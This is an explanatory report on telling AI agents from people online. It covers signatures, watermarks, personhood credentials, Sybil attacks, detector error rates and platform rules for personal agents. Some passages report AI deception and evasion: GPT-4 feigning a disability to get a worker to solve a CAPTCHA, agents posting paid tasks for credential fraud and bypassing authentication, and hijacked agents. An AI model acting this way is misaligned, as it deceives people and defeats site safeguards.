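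Even when an agent's operator is honest, a signature can't guarantee that the agent will behave well. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that an attacker can give it new instructions without changing the model itself. A hijacked agent's signature is still valid. Many organisations also can't tell their own agents apart by their credentials. A survey cited in *AI Identity* found that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys for online services, and only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own.

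### How many agents sign?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), published in February, examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local internet connections. The index found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclosed by default that they were AI. Three could watermark the images or other media they generated.

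Others have since begun signing requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported findings from DataDome, a bot-detection company, that Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October. By the end of the month, few Muse requests carried a signature. These sources count agents or describe individual companies, so they don't give the share of all AI requests that are signed.

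Operators have a reason not to sign, because a signature makes an agent easier to block. In the *FP-Agent* study, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself. Some agents also have no separate channel to sign. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, notes that they work inside the customer's own browser session and may look just like the customer.

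### What a missing mark shows

A valid mark is strong evidence of AI output or automated traffic, but a missing mark is weak evidence of a person unless most AI activity carries one. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all texts or visits come from AI, and a share $m$ of those carry a mark that the checker can recognise. If human activity never carries a mark, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr[\text{AI}\mid\text{no mark}]=\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)}.$$

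A missing mark therefore multiplies the odds of AI by $1-m$:

| Share of AI activity with a mark | Chance of AI without a mark, if AI is 10% of the total | Chance of AI without a mark, if AI is 50% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If only 5% of AI texts carry a mark, a missing mark barely changes the probability that AI wrote a text. Meunier and Major therefore tell websites to conclude nothing from an unsigned request. But even at that rate, a mark that is present can show almost conclusively that AI wrote the text. If AI writes 10% of texts and one human text in 50,000 wrongly appears marked, more than 99% of marked texts come from AI.

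The same calculation applies to bots in general. According to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*, Cloudflare counts nearly 58% of webpage requests as automated, a figure that includes search crawlers and scripts as well as AI agents. If 5% of the automated requests carried signatures, about 57% of unsigned requests would still be automated.

For text, $m$ can be much lower than the share of AI companies that use watermarks. A checker can detect a watermark only if the text came from a model that adds one, contains enough randomness, and keeps the mark through any editing, and if the checker has the right key. If 60% of AI text came from such models, 70% of that was long and varied enough, and 80% of the remainder survived editing, $m$ would be about 34% for a checker with every key. Laws that require watermarks can raise the first figure,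 but mainly among companies that obey them.

A high average can also mislead a website that is looking for impostors. Suppose it has 1,000 accounts: 500 people, 450 agents that sign openly, and 50 agents that pose as people and never sign. Because 90% of the agents sign, the chance that an unsigned account is an agent falls from 50% to 9.1%. But that drop comes entirely from setting aside the 450 agents that were not hiding. Among the accounts that claim to be people, there is still one impostor for every 10 real people, the same as if no agent had signed.

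## What does a proof of personhood prove?

A proof of personhood shows that an organisation once enrolled a real person, and that whoever runs an account has the secret tied to that enrolment. It doesn't show that that person is typing. It can still help a website by limiting how many accounts one operator can have. Watermarks and signed requests can't do this, since an operator who wants to pass for many people leaves them off.

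### Why someone has to keep a list

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate users. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under conditions he considered unrealistic for a large network. In his model, computers get information about one another only through messages, which show identities, such as public keys, but not which machine is behind each one. A dishonest computer can therefore present as many identities as the others will accept, instead of just one as an honest computer would.

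Without an authority, a member of the network could test newcomers herself. Two computers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member can then pass as 50 members. The tests also have to happen at the same moment, because otherwise one computer can take them one after another under any number of names.

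Members could instead accept anyone whom five existing members vouch for. An attacker who already has five accepted identities can then vouch for any number of new ones. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get many identities accepted if the members don't all test newcomers at the same time. If there are 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five in turn and get 200 identities accepted.

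An authority solves the problem only if it can tell whether an applicant already has an identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure this. A proof of personhood is an attempt to provide a way, for people rather than computers.

### From the enrolment desk to the forum

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that an authority could issue to certify that it believes the holder is a real person who hasn't had one from it before. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the holder must appear at each website under a separate pseudonym. Nobody should be able to connect these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The scheme relies on the fact that AI can't turn up somewhere in person and, as far as anyone knows, can't break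 well-designed cryptography.

Suppose Ana takes her passport to an issuer's office. A clerk checks the passport, confirms that its number isn't on the list of numbers already used, and adds it. Ana's phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The issuer lets her add the public one to a published list of valid keys. It records that her passport has served its purpose, but not which key is hers. (It also has to avoid recording the time at which each key joined the list, since that could give her away.)

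When Ana joins a forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In one form, the phone commits to a number, and the forum then sends a random challenge that only someone with a matching key can reliably answer. Anyone who knew the challenge in advance could fake an identical record of the exchange without a key, so the record can't contain any information about which key is Ana's.

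So far, nothing stops Ana from registering a hundred times. Her phone therefore also sends a pseudonym, which it computes from her secret $s$ and the name of the site:

$$P = F(s,\ \text{site},\ i), \qquad 1 \le i \le k.$$

The function $F$ always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can work backwards from $P$ to $s$. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone computed $P$ correctly. If the forum allows one account per person, $k$ is 1, and a second registration produces the same $P$, which the forum rejects. A forum that allows three accounts sets $k$ to 3. Ana's pseudonym at a shop is different, so the shop and the forum can't match the two by comparing lists.

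### Signing a token without seeing it

A second method uses blind signatures. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) builds on this method for the digital identity wallets that the European Union requires its member states to provide. An issuer checks Ana's state identity once in each period, called an epoch, and signs at most $k$ tokens for her without seeing them. Her browser later spends a token to open a session at a website.

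A toy version shows how someone can sign a number without seeing it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number if the signature is valid.

1. Ana's phone picks a token, 17, and a random blinding number, 2. It multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, and sends the remainder, 4.
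2. The issuer raises 4 to the 7th power and sends back the remainder, 16.
3. The phone divides 16 by its blinding number and gets 8, which is the issuer's signature on 17. Anyone can check it, because 8³ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17.

The issuer has seen 4 and 16, but not 17 or 8. Any other token that shares no factor with 33 could have produced the same 4 with a different blinding number, so even an issuer with unlimited computing power learns nothing about which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody else can work out the signing power.

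A pseudonym lets the forum recognise Ana when she returns and ban her, whereas a token shows only that some enrolled person opened a session. Porcelli notes that a site using tokens therefore can't refuse a particular visitor for the rest of the epoch, and that the issuer could refuse her new tokens but never sees what she did.

If a site accepts several issuers, the caps add up. In Porcelli's notation, the number of separate visitors that person $p$ can be at site $s$ during epoch $e$ is

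$$N(p,s,e)\le\sum_{i\in I_s}k_i,$$

where $I_s$ is the set of issuers that the site accepts and $k_i$ is the cap at issuer $i$. Three issuers with caps of 1, 2 and 2 allow one person to be five visitors. The bound assumes that every issuer is honest and that nobody enrols twice with the same issuer. The strength of the second assumption depends on what the issuer checks at enrolment.

### What each kind of enrolment attests

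Several projects have tried to supply the enrolment, or something close to it, with very different checks:

| Check | What it establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan (World) | Nobody with these eyes has enrolled before | One private operator runs the enrolment, and many people object to giving it biometric data |
| State identity (EU wallet) | A member state has issued this person an identity record | It leaves out people without a wallet, and current wallets don't enforce the cap |
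| Account, subscription or phone number (PACT) | The holder has something that takes money or effort to get | An attacker can get more at the same price |
| Simultaneous test (Idena) | Someone solved the test during a fixed period | Participants sold access to their keys |

World, the largest of them, scans irises with a football-sized device called the Orb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the number of people World had verified at about 17.9 million in April, up from the 6 million the company announced in July 2024. World had planned to verify a billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider's coverage of layoffs at World's developer.

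An iris scan proves uniqueness only if the system can compare it with everyone already enrolled, which becomes harder as the system grows. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer compared with 18 million others then has a 1.8% chance of a false match. With a billion people enrolled, the chance would be 63%. A system of that size needs a far lower error rate, or most honest newcomers would look like duplicates.

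World's legal disputes have mostly been about data. In January 2025, Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* described legal challenges around the world. Adler and colleagues note that some governments restricted World because they believed its data collection broke local law, and that some later lifted the restrictions.

The video-call service Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck were nonetheless adopting World's checks in October, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). A person on a Zoom call gets a blue badge after their phone's camera checks them against the Orb's record. Axios adds that each company chooses the level of verification it requires, so a World ID check may prove more at one company than at another.

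The EU wallet builds on an enrolment that states already carry out. By the end of December 2026, each member state must offer residents a free wallet containing an identity record that is unique within that state. A website could request the record directly, but it would first have to register with the authorities, and websites that received the same record could link that person's visits. In Porcelli's design, only the token issuer deals with the wallet, so websites don't have to register and never see the record.

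The design doesn't yet enforce its cap on tokens per person. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates. Under the current specification, users can delete that pseudonym, create another and show the wallet again to get $k$ more tokens. A person with two wallets also has two pseudonyms. EU officials have kept a stricter pseudonym as a long-term requirement, but the current technical concept doesn't support it.

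PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) doesn't try to identify unique people. Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, lists Cloudflare, Mozilla Firefox, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge as its backers. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that a website with a bot problem mainly needs to limit how much each visitor can do, and that such a limit works if it depends on something scarce. A company that already has a relationship with the user, such as a VPN provider with a paying subscriber, gives the browser anonymous endorsements. The browser exchanges one for a credential with a balance that websites can't see but can raise after good behaviour and lower after abuse.

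Mozilla calls phone numbers and email addresses naturally scarce, while Adler and colleagues argue that neither is scarce enough to show that two users are different people. Both can be right, because a rate limit only has to make extra identities cost something, while a credential has to ensure that each person gets only one. If a suitable phone number costs a dollar, 10,000 identities cost $10,000. That would deter someone who posts spam for a fraction of a cent per message, but perhaps not someone who wants to sway an election.

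A PACT website also can't give visitors with better endorsements more access at the start, because the system hides which company vouched for each visitor. Naming the company would reveal where else the visitor has an account. All newcomers therefore get the same initial access, which Mozilla says has to suit the weakest endorsement the site accepts.

Idena came closest to meeting Douceur's conditions without an authority. It had everyone take a test at the same time, so that each person could take only one. In Douceur's terms, the scarce resource was human attention, which people have in much more equal amounts than computing power. But Idena couldn't prevent its members from working for someone else. Porcelli cites research by Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues, who found that the network broke up into hidden pools. In most pools, an organiser used the members' keys and sometimes paid them for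 it. In May 2022, 23 parties controlled roughly two-fifths or more of all accounts.

### Who is answering?

Idena's tests could establish that people were present, but not who controlled the accounts. The same is true of every credential in the table. A valid proof from Ana's phone shows that an enrolled person's secret produced it. Ana may be at the keyboard, or she may have given the account to an AI agent, sold access to it or lost her phone. Porcelli acknowledges that a token means a person vouches for the visitor, and that no party can tell a program that spends Ana's tokens from Ana herself.

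Testing the account's user again after registration does not fix this, because an AI agent can relay the test to a paid worker and return the worker's answer. Even if a task existed that every person passed and no machine could, so that the total variation distance (TV) between people's answers and machines' answers was 1, relay would defeat it. The website would receive exactly what a person would have sent, and the TV would fall to 0, apart from any difference in timing.

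The AI in this example doesn't have to imitate people at all. The limits on detection discussed earlier depend on how closely AI behaviour resembles human behaviour, but relay would work even for a simple script.

Timing isn't much help in detecting relayed puzzles either. Forwarding a puzzle to another continent and back adds a fraction of a second, while the time people take to solve one varies by many seconds. A website could demand faster answers, but it would then reject slow people as well as relayed answers.

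By 2010, Porcelli notes, people were already selling this kind of relay, solving CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand. Adler and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, unable to see images, pretended to have a disability to persuade a worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. AI agents now also hire people more directly. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where agents post paid tasks, including credential fraud and getting past authentication, for a median payment of $25.

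The reverse happens when a person receives the questions and an AI supplies the answers. Ana could sit at her own computer, pass every check on her identity and type out a chatbot's replies word for word. On a video call, she could read them aloud.

A face check has the same gap. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes World's checks for banks, which include a liveness test meant to establish that a real face is in front of the camera. At best, this shows that the enrolled person was in front of the phone at that moment. Someone who rents out an account can look into the camera whenever the site requires it, then let the AI continue. Frequent checks make renting more of a nuisance and so more expensive, but they also inconvenience honest users.

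Who is in control depends on events that the website never detects. Suppose Ana posts a two-sentence comment. She may have written it herself, copied it from a chatbot without reading it, or asked for ten versions and chosen the one that best expressed her view. The text and keystrokes could be identical in all three cases. No remote test of behaviour can tell these cases apart, because it can use only what reaches the website. An exam supervisor could, but only by watching Ana herself.

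Adler and colleagues discuss a dating site that wants to forbid members from delegating their conversations to AI. The credential can't enforce this rule if a member hands the account to an AI after signing up. The site would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, so it would again be judging people by their behaviour.

### What a cap is worth

A credential that can't keep AI out can still limit how many accounts it runs. Suppose 1% of World's 18 million holders rent out their credentials, and a website allows one account per credential. The website then faces at most 180,000 AI-run accounts, where before it faced no limit. The cap depends on both numbers:

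| Share of holders who rent | One account each | Five accounts each | Fifty accounts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| 1% | 180,000 | 900,000 | 9 million |
| 10% | 1.8 million | 9 million | 90 million |

Nobody has measured how many World holders would rent out their credentials, so the 1% is only an illustration. Idena's record shows that the share can be much higher when a network is small and organisers pay. The column for one account each is also optimistic for Porcelli's present design, in which $k$ limits the total sessions one pseudonym can open across all websites. An issuer therefore has to set $k$ well above what an ordinary reader needs.

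The cap limits the number of AI accounts but not their share of the total. If all the other holders joined the same site, 180,000 rented accounts would make up 1% of its members. On a forum with 20,000 honest members, they would outnumber people nine to one. A small site needs much stricter enrolment than a large one to get the same protection, unless renters aren't interested in it.

Cost may matter more than the cap itself. At the 2010 price, paying people to solve 180,000 CAPTCHAs cost $180. Renting 180,000 credentials at $25 each would cost $4.5 million, though this figure is rough because $25 was the median for a mixture of tasks, not the price of a personhood credential. A renter can also use each credential at many websites. If an operator used all of them on 1,000 sites, the cost would be $4,500 per site, or 2.5 cents per account.

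Bans also work better when the supply of credentials is limited. An operator who can open accounts freely replaces each one that the website closes. If the website recognises each credential by its pseudonym, a banned credential can't come back. If the site banned 10% of the remaining rented accounts every month, and nobody else started renting, the 180,000 accounts would fall to about 51,000 after a year. However, an honest person banned by mistake couldn't come back either.

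The scheme therefore helps most against harm that depends on having many accounts. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who has an AI run a romance scam from a verified dating profile. The credential doesn't prevent the scam, but it limits the scammer to one profile instead of hundreds. The scheme would do little against a single false reference or one fraudulent call to a bank.

### Who gets left out?

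Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a World Bank figure that Adler and colleagues cite. A scheme that relies on passports or state wallets excludes them. Adler and colleagues suggest that websites accept credentials from several issuers, so that people excluded by one can use another. They don't endorse any one method, but they note that supporters of biometrics often argue that it can reach most people because nearly everyone has fingerprints. They also expect less exclusion if websites use credentials for extra features rather than basic access. Porcelli concedes that his own design excludes people living outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device, and he offers no remedy.

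*PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that PACT would harm legitimate visitors who have no relationship with an issuer. Its examples include users of Tor (a network that hides people's addresses), alternative browsers, security researchers and web archiving programs. Mozilla replies that a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, as they can today. However, this would also let in any bot that can solve the CAPTCHA.

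People who choose not to enrol may also suffer. If most accounts on a forum carry a badge, readers may start to treat accounts without one as bots. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this could discredit genuine speech, and that a hostile government could exploit it by denying credentials to its critics.

### Who can watch, and who can refuse?

Designers mainly use cryptography to address fears of surveillance. Tools for Humanity, World's developer, says the Orb deletes its data after each check and puts an encrypted copy on the user's phone. Multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without pooling their data, protects fragments of the iris codes. World's product chief is quoted in Nusca's newsletter as saying that everything is open source and that others can audit it. But publishing the plans doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows them, and Adler and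 colleagues warn that it is hard to prove such hardware has no hidden means of access.

Even perfect cryptography protects only the credential, so websites can still recognise Ana by her network address or browser. If she collects tokens at 9:00 and opens a session at 9:01, an issuer and a website that compare their records can guess that the session is hers. Her browser avoids this by collecting tokens well ahead of time.

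But in Porcelli's design, the tokens that Ana stores in advance work at any website that accepts the issuer, so a dishonest site can take a token she has just spent there and use it elsewhere. *Anonymous credentials* (2026) describes tokens that the user ties to one website or date without showing the issuer which. This prevents the theft, but Ana then has to know in advance which website she will visit, or request a token when she visits, which reveals the time to the issuer.

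The issuer also gains power over everyone who depends on it, because it can refuse to enrol real people or issue credentials to people who don't exist. If a corrupt issuer signs a million fake credentials, every website that trusts it will accept a million fake people. Privacy protections make this fraud harder to notice. Under PACT, a website sees only that some trusted company vouched for a visitor, so it can't tell which company keeps vouching for bots. Mozilla proposes that websites use multi-party computation to calculate an overall score for each company without learning which company vouched for any particular visitor.

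Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, so that people can avoid one they distrust. They accept that each extra issuer raises the number of accounts a person can have. With ten issuers and a cap of 1 at each, the 180,000 renters in the earlier example could supply up to 1.8 million accounts.

Several researchers on the paper worked for OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded Tools for Humanity. The paper discloses the connection and states that it doesn't endorse World or any other system.

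### Stolen and coerced credentials

A stolen credential gives the same valid proof as one that its owner is using. So does a credential that an employer, a relative or a criminal has forced someone to hand over. The usual remedy is to make credentials expire, or to check from time to time that the original holder still has them. If credentials last a month, a thief can use one for a month at most. Expiry does less against coercion, because whoever forced someone to hand over a credential can also force them to renew it.

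Governments can apply pressure more directly. In Porcelli's design, a government that revokes Ana's identity record also stops her from getting new tokens. Her existing tokens remain valid until the epoch ends, so a longer epoch protects her better against the government but gives a thief more time to use stolen tokens.

Replacing a lost credential creates another conflict. Suppose Ana loses her phone, and the issuer has kept no record of which credential was hers. It can't cancel the old one, and if it gives her a new one, she or whoever has the phone may end up with two. An issuer that kept the record could cancel the right credential but would know more about her. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry periods as a compromise, and note that someone with credentials from several issuers can use another one while waiting for a replacement.

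Some cryptographers have tried to directly deter people from renting out their credentials. Porcelli mentions one scheme that reveals a token's owner after too many uses in one place, and another that makes selling dangerous by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. Neither is part of any current standard. Both would also hurt people who never chose to sell, since a criminal who took Ana's credential by force could expose her name or steal her secret.

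## What should a website do when its bot detection is unreliable?

A website whose detector makes mistakes should ban accounts only on very strong evidence, and otherwise use measures that do little harm when applied to a person by mistake. It can also prevent much of the damage bots do by limiting what any account can do, without working out who is human.

### Half of the flagged accounts belong to people

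Suppose a site has a million accounts, and AI runs 1% of them. The site's detector catches 95% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 AI accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 people. The detector classifies about 99% of accounts correctly, but 51% of the accounts it flags belong to people.

A slightly less accurate detector does far more harm. In Schnell's version of the calculation, the detector also catches 95% of AI essays but wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI writes 1% of all essays, only 16% of the flagged essays are by AI.

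The result also depends on how common AI is. For the detector with a 1% false-positive rate:

| Share of accounts run by AI | AI accounts flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are AI | Same share, if a second independent detector agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 90% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

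A flag multiplies the odds that an account is AI by 0.95/0.01, or 95. If 1% of accounts are AI, the odds start at 1 to 99, so one flag makes them roughly even, and a second flag of the same quality raises them to about 91 to 1.

The second detector helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Both may wrongly flag someone who uses dictation software, for example. If the second detector also flags half of the 9,900 wrongly flagged people, only 65% of the accounts that both detectors flag are AI.

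The site also needs to start from the right estimate of how many of its accounts are run by bots. Bots make more than half of the webpage requests that Cloudflare counts, but that doesn't mean they run more than half of all accounts, since one crawler can make millions of requests without an account. The share may also be much higher among accounts opened yesterday than among ten-year-old ones.

If a site estimates the share of AI accounts from its own flags, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the detector flags 19,400 of a million accounts and its error rates are as stated, about 10,000 accounts are AI. But if the true false-positive rate is 1.5%, the same number of flags implies only about 4,700 AI accounts, and 77% of the flagged accounts belong to people. If the rate is 1.94%, all the flagged accounts could belong to people.

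Some detectors can also stop working without the site's operators noticing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that when a site on the free version of Google's reCAPTCHA v3 exceeds a million checks in a month, the service gives every visitor a score of 0.9, with no visible sign that it has stopped scoring. A score of 0.9 normally indicates a probable person.

### When to act on a flag

Let $p$ be the probability that an account is AI. Let $C_H$ be the cost of acting against a person by mistake, and $C_A$ the harm that the site fails to prevent if it leaves an AI account alone. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_H$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_A$. The site should therefore act when

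$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C_H}{C_A}.$$

Suppose a wrongly banned customer costs the site $50, and an AI account does $5 of damage. Banning an account then makes sense only if the odds that it is AI are better than 10 to 1, or about 91%. An account with one flag is roughly as likely to be human as AI. If the site banned everyone with one flag, it would lose $495,000 in customers to prevent $47,500 of damage.

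Suppose the site can instead slow an account down, for example by delaying its posts. This costs a real customer 20 cents' worth of annoyance and prevents $4 of the $5 of damage a bot would do. A delay is then worthwhile if the odds that the account is a bot are at least 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Slowing down all the flagged accounts costs about $2,000 and prevents $38,000 of damage, so the flag easily justifies a delay even though it is far too weak to justify a ban.

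The option of slowing an account down also raises the standard for a ban. A ban prevents only one dollar more damage than a delay, but a mistaken ban costs $49.80 more than a mistaken delay. A ban is therefore the better choice only when the odds that the account is a bot are at least about 50 to 1. Two independent flags are enough, because they bring the odds to 91 to 1.

The harm from a detection error varies from page to page, so one cutoff for a whole site is a poor policy. Rijo notes that most sites using reCAPTCHA v3 treat a score of 0.5 as the dividing line. Refusing a newsletter sign-up does almost no harm, but at a checkout each extra challenge or false positive can mean an abandoned cart, as a Shopify engineer points out in The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

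The answer also depends on whose losses the site counts. A marketplace may lose $50 when it bans an honest seller, but the seller may lose $2,000 of income. Counting both losses raises the odds required for a ban from 10 to 1 to 410 to 1, even before considering the milder option.

An appeal reduces the harm of wrongly flagging a person as a bot if that person can win it quickly. The site shouldn't judge the appeal by how human it sounds, since an AI can write one that sounds human too. It needs other evidence, such as a purchase history or a phone call to a number already on file.

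Appeal figures are also easy to misread. If a site bans 1,000 accounts, 100 owners appeal and 60 win, then at least 6% of the bans were wrong. If the owners who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, 60% of the bans were wrong.

### Measures that don't depend on who is human

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that many site owners are asking the wrong question when they try to tell bots from humans, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Knowing that a visitor is a bot doesn't tell an owner other things they may need to know, such as whether traffic is part of an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify its load, or whether someone is gaming the ads.

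The main policies differ in what the site has to find out:

| Policy | What the site has to know | What happens to an honest person it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI | Whether the visitor is an AI | Loses access |
| Challenge | Whether the visitor can pass a test meant for people | Loses time, or can't get in |
| Rate limit | How much this account or address has done | Has to wait |
| Fee | Whether the visitor has paid | Pays, which is harder for people with little money |
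| Credential at a sensitive step | Whether an enrolled or authorised person is behind the account | Can't finish that step without the credential |
| Rule on conduct | What the account did | Gets a penalty only if the site misjudges the act |

Only the first two depend on telling people from AI, and challenges have become a bad way to do it. Rijo cites a 2023 study of 1,400 people, by Searles, Tsudik and colleagues, in which people read distorted text correctly 50–84% of the time and software nearly 100%. Because people fail such a test more often than software does, failing it is evidence that the visitor is human.

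A challenge can still impose a small cost on bot operators, but it costs people more. The solving service 2Captcha advertises answers to a common reCAPTCHA puzzle for $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand, or at most 0.3 cents each. A person who values their time at $15 an hour loses 13 cents' worth in 32 seconds, the average time Cloudflare reported for its challenges before it replaced them with Turnstile. Turnstile reduced the average to about one second, which saves people about 8,600 hours per million challenges.

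A rate limit can work better than banning the accounts a detector flags. Suppose each of the 10,000 AI accounts tries to post 500 messages a day, and the site limits every account to 50. AI posts fall from 5 million a day to 500,000, a drop of 90%. If one person in a thousand posts more than 50 times a day, the limit affects 990 people, and all of them keep their accounts. Banning every flagged account would cut AI posts by 95% but would also ban 9,900 people.

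A bot operator can get around a per-account rate limit by opening more accounts. The limit therefore needs to count something scarce, so a site might combine it with a credential that caps the number of accounts per person. Counting by network address is less reliable, because many people can share one. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that normally allows 10 requests a second but allows 100 from an address that appears to belong to a shared service.

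Delays and queues work only by reducing how much each account can do. They don't test an operator's patience, because an agent can wait 30 minutes in a queue for one scarce concert ticket with almost no burden on its operator, while many people would give up.

Instead of charging a fee, a website can make the visitor's browser do a calculation before each page loads. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, does this. If the calculation takes one second of processor time per page, someone who opens 50 pages uses less than a minute. A scraper copying 10 million pages needs about 116 days of processor time, though 100 processors could finish in just over a day. The calculation therefore discourages mass copying of pages that aren't worth much, but it doesn't deter an agent that visits one page to commit fraud.

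A website can enforce rules on conduct without knowing whether a person or a program broke them. For example, a forum can remove spam, and a shop can cancel orders placed with stolen cards. Such rules also let a site keep the bots it wants. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a directory in which bots lose their verified status if they abuse a site's trust.

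But on some sites, an AI does harm just by taking part. A researcher who surveys people can't use an AI's answer, even if it is polite and honest, and a member of a dating site may want to know that a person is writing. Limits on spam don't solve this problem, so these sites still have to rely on detection or credentials, though both have gaps.

### Customers who send an agent

In early October, the software engineer Alex Wennerberg was trying out Instinct, an AI assistant that does online chores, when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. According to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026), eBay removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account because it suspected someone had broken in.

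eBay was right that the activity was unusual, but Wennerberg had allowed it. His case shows why better detection doesn't solve the problem of delegated agents. Suppose a site's detector never makes a mistake, and finds 10,000 accounts in which an AI is active. In 9,000 of them, the AI is a customer's assistant, and in the other 1,000 it belongs to a spammer. If the site bans all 10,000, nine out of ten bans hit a customer.

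The threshold rule still works, but $p$ must be the probability of abuse instead of AI. In this example, even if the site detects AI perfectly, the odds that an AI-run account is abusive are 1 to 9, far below the 10 to 1 that a ban requires. As more customers use agents, the odds of abuse among AI-run accounts fall further.

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots have made this situation common. *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a Google employee's presentation to a standards meeting, described agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems look for automation and agents are automated. It also conceded that users, agents and websites all want these visits to succeed, and that anti-abuse operators were obstructing them.

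Cloudflare proposed a general rule for such cases in November 2026. Under this rule, users and websites should have the same business relationship and security responsibilities whether or not the user acts through an agent. On this view, a site should be able to recognise a customer who sends an agent, serve them, and hold them responsible for what it does. The agent's operator should be accountable too, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

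Cloudflare, which sells the tools it recommends, also argues that blocking will stop being practical, because a site can ask a few visitors to switch off a VPN but can't turn away most of its traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that the company gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date by which agents might outnumber people.

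Some of those tools let a site avoid an all-or-nothing decision. For each personal agent that Cloudflare supports, the owner can allow it, block it, or block it only on pages with ads, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). A publisher that loses advertising income when an agent reads an article could block the agent on those pages and still let it manage a subscription. Another tool, the Hashed User ID, lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent, but it doesn't help with visitors who have no account.

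In a case like Wennerberg's, a site could hold the new listings and ask the account holder to approve them. An honest seller would face a short wait instead of losing the account, so weak evidence would be enough to justify the hold. The site would also learn whether the account holder had agreed to the listings, which is what matters.

The approval request has to reach the person, though. Some people let Instinct tidy their email, so an agent with that access might approve a request sent there. A passkey that the owner unlocks on a phone would be safer. For a payment, the request should also show the amount and the recipient, in case someone has tricked the agent into paying the wrong person.

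### What large platforms now require

Most large platforms that have set rules for AI agents decide which ones to admit, and a customer's permission is often not enough. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after Meta refused to exclude Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and to respect a site's decision not to take part.

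Others have drawn the line in different places:

- eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents", according to AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*. That phrase describes buying, while Wennerberg's agent was selling.
- Yelp, a review site, admits only agents that pay for its data, as Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reports.
- JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons.
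- Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents.
- In China, 155 apps, including WeChat and Alipay, refuse automated actions by the Doubao phone assistant, according to 智东西's *Muse豆包遭集体“拉黑”，AI还能替我办事吗？* (2026).

Under the threshold rule, banks have the strongest case for refusing suspected bots, since one wrong transfer can do far more harm than a refused login. InternetUA reports that JPMorgan's finance chief objected to agents that use shared login details and read the screen to move money. He also warned that customers who hand over their login details may be liable for what the agent does.

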